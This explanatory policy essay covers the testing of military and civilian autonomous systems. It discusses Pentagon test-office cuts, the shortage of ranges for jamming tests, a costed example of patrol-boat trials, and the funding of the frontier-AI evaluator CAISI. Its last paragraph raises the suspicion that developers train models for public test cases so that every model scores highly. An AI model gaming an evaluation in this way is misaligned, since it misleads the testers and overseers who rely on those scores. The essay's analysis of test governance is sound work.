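The assurance case for the patrol boat needs 29 full patrols, an outside team with a jammer, and a simulator that engineers have checked in rough seas. Money alone doesn't guarantee any of these, since a coast guard can have a budget for jamming tests but nowhere to hold them.

### What is in short supply

The most detailed public account of these shortages comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal 2024 annual report, DOT&E reported that no US range had enough jammers, or enough kinds of jammer, to imitate those of a major military power. Ranges also had trouble jamming and spoofing GPS frequently and at several sites at once, partly because of civil aviation rules.

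Most equipment that imitates enemy radars copies only the signals they send out, not the processing that lets a modern radar react to its target. Testers therefore learn how a system copes with a fixed signal but not with an enemy who adapts. Recent programmes for protecting ships by electronic warfare had only two validated models of enemy threats to test against.

DOT&E also considered live testing alone too slow and too restricted by safety rules to establish confidence in autonomous vessels. It asked for simulated ranges that run a vessel's real hardware and software, and for money to measure how the vessel's sensors perceive their surroundings in all the conditions it will meet. A year later, in *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2025, it repeated the request for simulated ranges and the complaint about the two threat models.

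The 2025 chapter includes no request for autonomous machines that testers could run until they break. The closest item is a remote-controlled destroyer that lets the Navy fly target missiles at a ship with nobody aboard. The destroyer is near the end of its service life. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Navy decide whether to keep this capability, and the Navy partly agreed.

| Scarce resource | Evidence missing without it |
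|---|---|
| Ranges that allow jamming and spoofing | Whether the whole boat, and not just its receiver, copes with a lost or false position |
| Realistic threat emulators | How the boat performs against an enemy who reacts to it |
| Validated simulators | How often it fails in conditions too rare or dangerous to stage |
| Instrumented units to run to failure | When wear and accumulated errors make it unsafe |
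| Trained testers | Which hazards the developer overlooked |
| Shared incident data | Whether a fault that one operator has met also threatens others |

Norway shares one of these resources. Every year, its authorities jam and spoof satellite navigation for about a week around a village on the island of Andøya, and companies and researchers from other countries can bring their own equipment. A boatbuilder can therefore test a boat against jamming and spoofing without owning a range, but the event is too short to show how the boat would perform on a 60-day patrol.

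### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025).

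Accounts of the office's original size differ. The table of authorised civilian positions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting number as 126. The office was therefore cut by 66% or 76%, and has since recovered to 51% or 36% of its original size, respectively.

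The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. Even so, the office had about 3.8 programmes for each civilian position in January 2026, up from either 3.0 or 2.1 before the cut, depending on whether it had 89 or 126 positions then.

Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which jamming tests depend on. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and the reorganisation closed its directorate for emerging technologies. GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented weaknesses, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Such cases may take years to appear, and a smaller office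 is less likely to record them.

Congress responded by requiring the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence act, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In August 2026, a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) argued that the Pentagon was not complying. The letter also objected that DOT&E had removed all its annual reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. POGO, a watchdog group, keeps copies of the reports.

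### New money for test sites

While the test office shrank, Congress put new money into test facilities. According to Autonomy Global's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, the budget law of July 2025 includes $174 million for a proving ground for robotic and autonomous systems and $250 million for a digital test environment. MeriTalk's *Reconciliation package pours billions into AI, cyber programs* lists another $124 million for AI at the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. A further $188 million is for both developing and testing autonomous maritime technology, as DefenseScoop reported when the law was still a bill.

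The same law provides about $4.9 billion for uncrewed boats and submersibles, 28 times as much as for the proving ground. The boats' own programmes may also pay for tests, so this ratio doesn't show that the proving ground is too small. The Pentagon has until September 2029 to spend the money and has classified large parts of its spending plan, according to Defense One (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new site will allow jamming or have room for runs of several weeks.

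A House defence bill listed by Bill Sponsor has sections on a repository for test data, regional test hubs and flight corridors for testing small drones. A Senate bill would withhold some funding for test instruments until the Pentagon reports on a common design for the instruments used on uncrewed vessels.

### What two expert studies recommended

A committee of the US National Academies found in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the Air Force tested AI with improvised procedures. The committee recommended a senior official with authority over all AI testing, a permanent red-team activity, better simulators, and AI training for everyone from new recruits to generals. It also wanted aircraft and other platforms to record data in service in a form engineers could use to retrain and retest their models.

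CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), which covers the whole Department of Defense, recommends contracts that require developers to disclose where a system uses AI, so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI". It also recommends that the department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, and that testers and operators help choose performance measures early on.

The Pentagon has acted on some of this advice. The Academies' committee noted that DOT&E had published no department-wide guidance on testing AI, and DOT&E issued its manual in December 2024. The $250 million for a digital test environment could pay for the shared tools that CNAS wants. DARPA's SABER programme provides a red team, but only for 24 months.

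Progress on staffing has been worse. The staff cuts went against the Academies' advice to build up expertise. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon policies governing most weapons spending still largely failed to involve testers early. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

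The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) shifts attention from military systems to frontier AI, which it says exposes weaknesses in both testing and US governance. A military buyer can refuse a system that fails its tests, but a company that releases an AI model to the public has no such buyer, so better tests alone would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

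### Three ways to spend $6 million

Operators rarely publish what a day at sea costs, so the prices in this example are assumptions. Suppose the patrol boat costs $10,000 a day to run, including staff ashore. The 29 patrols in its assurance case would then cost $17.4 million, a tenth of the budget for the US proving ground. The coast guard has $6 million, enough for 600 days with one boat or 60 days with ten. It could instead spend $5 million on building and validating a simulator and the remaining $1 million on computing, at one cent a run.

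| Plan | What $6 million buys | What it supports if all goes well | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance trial | 10 patrols of 60 days | At least a 74% chance of completing a 60-day patrol | How long patrols can last |
| Short trials | 42 trials of 14 days | At least a 93% chance of completing 14 days | Which waters and seasons the boat can work in |
| Simulation | 100 million simulated encounters | An estimate of a one-in-a-million collision risk with a standard error of 10%, if the simulator is right | Which faults to fix first, and which software version to install |

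The trial figures are for 95% confidence and assume independent runs. Ten boats that sail together meet the same storms, so the coast guard would do better to send five in summer and five in winter.

If the boat's failure rate is constant, the short trials are the better choice because they would support the same claim of about 74% for a full patrol, and the coast guard could spread them over more places and seasons. But if failures increase with the cube of running time, the short trials would produce about one-eighteenth as many failures as the endurance trial. If a design fault stops every boat on day 40, only the endurance trial would reveal it, and would do so ten times.

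The value of the $6 million endurance trial depends on what the coast guard would do with the result. Suppose it is about to order a fleet, and a day-40 fault would cost $40 million more to fix after delivery than before. If there is a 20% chance that the fault exists, the trial saves $8 million on average, which is more than its price. At 10% it saves $4 million, so the coast guard would need other reasons to run it. If the coast guard plans to bring every boat home after ten days, it should spend the money on something else.

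None of the three plans would provide enough evidence for the coast guard's intended claim of a 90% chance of completing a patrol. With $6 million, the coast guard would have to accept a weaker claim, shorten the patrols, or collect the remaining evidence in service.

### Does testing cost more than it saves?

The case against more testing before release is that delay can lead to deaths. If the example robotaxi fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, avoided serious crashes at the rate Waymo reports, postponing its launch by a year would lead to about 42 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

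In 2017 Nidhi Kalra, a co-author of RAND's study of test mileage, and David Groves modelled this choice for the United States. In most of their scenarios, releasing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. But they took the 10% as given, and developers can't establish it from deaths in testing before release.

The argument is also much weaker for software updates, because cars keep driving with the old version while engineers test the new one. If an update would prevent 10% of serious crashes, delaying it by four weeks would lead to about 0.02 additional serious crashes in the example fleet, assuming Waymo's rate of such crashes.

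Hegseth made a military version of the case in November 2025, when he said, according to Military Times, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops can't use a drone that is still on a test range, and the enemy's equipment improves in the meantime. A drone that spends two years in tests against old jammers may be less useful than one that reaches troops now and gets an update every month.

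Developers can also learn more from monitored deployment than from tests. No test programme could have funded Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Learning from deployment works well when failures happen one at a time, do limited harm and lead to repairs, but it works less well for common-cause failures and attacks.

Suppose a shared fault stops a whole fleet once every five years on average. The fault has only an 18% chance of appearing in the first year of service, however many cars are in the fleet. If the fleet starts with 100 cars and doubles every year, it will have 3,200 after five years, so a fault that appears late does far more damage.

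Attackers may also choose to wait. A hostile navy that discovers how to capture a rival's uncrewed boats has good reason to keep the method secret until a war. Years of patrols without incident would then be no evidence that the boats are secure, and their owner would discover the weakness only once the war had begun.

Developers can therefore leave much of the evidence about ordinary failures to a gradual release and concentrate their earlier tests on shared faults, long runs and attacks. Some of these tests cause little delay. Engineers need minutes to set a counter just below its limit, or an afternoon to cut the server connection to a group of cars on a closed track. A 60-day endurance run takes longer, but a coast guard could use the boats on short patrols in the meantime.

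### Who should pay, and who should run the tests?

A developer has good reason to pay for endurance runs of its own product, because it profits from selling it. It has less reason to build a range for jamming tests that its competitors can also use, or to publish its failures while they keep theirs private. Governments could fund shared test ranges and failure data through taxes or a levy on the industry.

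A company can pay for a test without choosing the tester. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. The assigned auditors received fixed fees from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their work. They reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. A regulator could assign safety assessors to robotaxi companies in a similar way.

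The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier AI models for the US government. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for reliable assessments. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI, but this was start-up funding and isn't directly comparable with an annual budget.

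Realistic test material alone could use up much of CAISI's budget. A testing company told Axios that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If five developers each released six models a year, CAISI could spend at most $500,000 on each model, the price of five to ten vulnerabilities.

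The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory but let developers release a model if the agency missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would have little power under such a rule. The proposal relies on private assessors for other checks, but the institute suggests that a government body might be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five leading developers.

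Government testers can lose their independence too. Hegseth wanted weapons sooner and also controlled the staffing of the office that could object to them. The reorganisation abolished deputy director posts that had carried roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the armed services. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether DOT&E's director has enough authority over staffing and leadership posts, and whether the Pentagon needs its own repository of test data instead of one run by a contractor.

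A shared repository would also be useful outside the military. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation workers, so they can describe mistakes to an agency that doesn't regulate them. A similar system for autonomous machines would need to record the type of each failure, the software version and the distance or hours of operation.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, calls for public, standardised test tools. With these, a small developer or a foreign regulator could repeat a test without designing its own. But if the test cases were also public, developers could train their models for the test. An expert quoted by Axios suspects this when every model scores 95%. A test body could publish its tools and scoring rules but release test cases only after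 it stops using them.
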